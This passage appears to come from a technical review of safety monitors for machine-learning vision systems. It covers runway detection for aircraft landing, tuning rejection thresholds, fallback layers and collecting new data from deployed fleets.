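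When Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic training images, only 64% satisfied the limits on position and angle. They removed the rest and trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on images of 22 runways. They then added three monitors:

- The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and orientation with the approach cone. It can't check the weather, because the dataset doesn't record it.
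- The OOD monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The OMS monitor looks for likely mistakes by the model, using a version of Outside-the-Box. It draws its boxes around the network's last-layer values for runways it found correctly in training, and raises an alarm when new values fall outside.

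The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The detector failed to meet a strict standard for locating the runway on 20.2% of them. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Monitors | Wrong and accepted, share of all images | Right but rejected, share of all images | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
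| OOD | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Using all three monitors roughly halves the number of errors that get through, mostly because they reject 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have reduced accepted errors from 20.2% to about 12% of all images. The system is still wrong on 17.7% of the images it accepts. Only the OMS monitor was much better than chance at picking out errors.

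This judges the ODD monitor a little too harshly. The monitor enforces the conditions of the safety claim, and the claim doesn't cover operation outside the approach cone, so rejecting a correct answer there isn't really a loss. The OOD monitor, meanwhile, is deliberately simple. Dario and colleagues see the results as evidence that the monitors complement one another, but they say that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

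They then degraded the test images with blur, fog, brightness and noise, each at three levels, without changing the recorded position of the aircraft. The ODD monitor can't detect such changes, so they tested only the other two. These are some of the results, converted to shares of the errors and of the correct answers:

| Test images | Detector's error rate | Errors caught by OOD monitor | Errors caught by OMS monitor | Correct answers rejected by OOD monitor |
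|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.2% | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Frosted-glass blur, medium | 38.6% | 16% | 16% | 22% |
| Fog, heavy | 29.3% | 96% | 27% | 94% |
| Random noise, heavy | 81.6% | 100% | 6% | 100% |

The OOD monitor's detection rate ranges from 16% to 100% with no change to the monitor or its threshold. Medium frosted-glass blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the monitor rejected about the same share of images as before, so it effectively failed to detect the blur. In heavy fog it rejected nearly everything, although the detector was still correct on 71% of the images. An engineer who had tested only noise could have reported a 100% detection rate in the safety case. The OMS monitor, the best of the three on the original images, caught 6% of the errors under heavy noise.

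### Monitoring what the network has found

Valentin and colleagues studied situation representation in the same application by training a vision transformer to locate the four corners of a runway. Its median error on test images was 1.9 pixels, and they note that errors above two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

Researchers decomposed the network's internal features into 512 recurring patterns. The images came from two simulators and two satellite-image services, which differ in appearance but all show runway approaches. A pattern that occurs about equally often in all four sources probably reflects the runway itself, such as a painted marking or the edge of the tarmac, while one concentrated in one or two sources more likely reflects the style of the images. The researchers called the more evenly spread half of the patterns "contentful" and found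 that they accounted for 82% of the network's reliance.

This is encouraging, but the score didn't distinguish a good network from a worse one. A network trained from scratch had a mean error of 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the pretrained one, but its reliance on contentful patterns was almost the same, at 80%.

Their monitor checks for 34 of the 512 patterns and rejects the image if too few are present. It separated images containing a runway from images cropped so that all four corners were out of frame, with an AUROC of 0.96. Unlike a distance score, it can also show which expected features are missing, and a safety reviewer could inspect those directly.

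The test is easy, however, because an image without runway corners has no right answer and the monitor learned from examples of such images. Cases where the runway is visible but the network misplaces a corner are harder, and the 0.96 doesn't measure how well the monitor catches them. Valentin and colleagues also point out that if all four image sources share something irrelevant, such as clear skies, their method will count it as content.

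### Setting a threshold without the threat

Engineers have to choose a monitor's rejection threshold without examples of an unknown threat. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters, using every combination of three image datasets, two networks and four monitors. It exposed each of the 24 combinations to nine threats, such as new classes, blur and adversarial attacks. The monitor's task was to reject the classifier's mistakes.

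For each of the 216 cases they tuned the threshold on four different sets of images: ordinary images alone, ordinary images with examples of the threat, ordinary images with the eight other threats, and all of these together. Ordinary images are useful for this because the classifier gets some of them wrong. One of the measures they tuned for was

$$\text{g-mean} = \sqrt{(\text{share of errors rejected}) \times (\text{share of correct answers accepted})}.$$

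A monitor that rejects 60% of errors and accepts 90% of correct answers scores about 0.73, and one that rejects everything scores zero. Another common measure, F1, sometimes led to a threshold that rejected every image when the numbers of errors and correct answers were very different.

Thresholds tuned with examples of the actual threat worked best. Adding other threats didn't make up for not having those examples, and overall it was better to tune on ordinary images alone using the g-mean. Mixing the other eight threats with examples of the actual threat made those examples useless, apparently because they were too small a share of the set. In one case the researchers examined closely, the varied threats spread out the scores of both right and wrong answers, which moved the threshold away from where it should have been.

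A team that doesn't know what it will face shouldn't expect a miscellaneous collection of strange images to help it set the threshold, or expect the performance reported in studies that tuned on the test threat. Dang and colleagues note that engineers who do know the threat would normally put examples of it in the training data, so thresholds work best where a monitor is least necessary. On measures that balance missed errors against false alarms, the usual rule of accepting 95% of correct answers did worse than tuning for the g-mean. These were all small-image classification tasks, though, and the comparison ranks the methods but doesn't measure how much safety each one adds.

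### Fallbacks and other layers

A safety case doesn't have to depend on the monitor alone. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* argues that engineers should judge the whole robot, since an error in one component may not matter. A delivery drone that fails to recognise a distant bird will probably be fine, but one that misses a nearby tree may crash. A single missed detection may also be harmless even when ten in a row are not. Similarly, Dario and colleagues score each landing image separately, but an aircraft could rely on its last known position when a few images are rejected. Rejecting 31% of images unnecessarily therefore doesn't mean abandoning 31% of landings.

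The robot can also avoid unfamiliar conditions. A drone with little data on fast manoeuvres can fly slowly, which makes monitoring easier and means the drone needs a fallback less often.

Fallbacks bring their own risks. A drone that lands whenever its camera becomes unreliable may come down on a busy road, and the engineers have to show that it won't. Haider and colleagues describe an earlier proposal in which a monitor hands control to a safe fallback whenever necessary. The claim was that only the recovery system would then need certification, not the machine-learning component. But that works only if the monitor recognises when to hand over, and the proposal left the monitor's design to future work. It therefore depends on the detection rate that Kläs and colleagues say nobody can justify.

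Several layers are much stronger than one if they fail independently. Suppose a monitor misses 40% of the classifier's dangerous errors and a speed-limit map fails to correct 10% of them. Together they let through 4% if their failures are independent, but as many as 10% if the monitor also misses every error the map fails to correct. A temporary speed limit at roadworks could make their failures coincide, since the sign may look unusual to the classifier and be missing from the map. Unfamiliar conditions are likely to cause such joint failures, so engineers need a reason to believe the failures are independent before they multiply the rates.

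Kläs and colleagues treat advanced OOD detectors as a "last line of defense" that catches some of the conditions everyone overlooked. A reasonable way to test a safety case is to remove the detector and see whether the remaining evidence still supports the claim. In the stop-sign example it does, if the estimate of $u$ is sound. If the claim fails without the detector, the case depends on a detection rate that nobody has measured, and the engineers should narrow the ODD or add a check whose effect they can test.

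### Collecting new cases

After release, the system encounters some of the conditions its designers missed. Hodge and colleagues recommend watching for sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and slow ones, such as crops growing around a farm robot. An alarm may lead engineers to retrain the model and the detector and to revise the safety case. They can't reuse the old test results, because a retrained model may fail on images that the old one got right.

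A fleet records far more data than anyone can store or label. *A System-Level View* warns against keeping only data from failures, because a reliable system fails too rarely to supply enough of it, even when its learned components often make errors. Even adding all the data to the training set may not help with very rare conditions. Labelling the inputs on which the model is most uncertain is more efficient, but it will miss those the model gets wrong with high confidence.

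It would therefore be worth labelling a random sample too. If 0.05% of a fleet's images fall outside the domain, 100,000 random images will contain about 50 of them. This would provide a direct estimate of $u$ and a representative sample of the out-of-domain inputs that the fleet has met, which wasn't available before release. If the detector had flagged 25 of the 50, its detection rate would be between about 36% and 64%, with 95% confidence. That estimate is rough and applies to the past year's roads, so the detector could still always miss a sign introduced next year.
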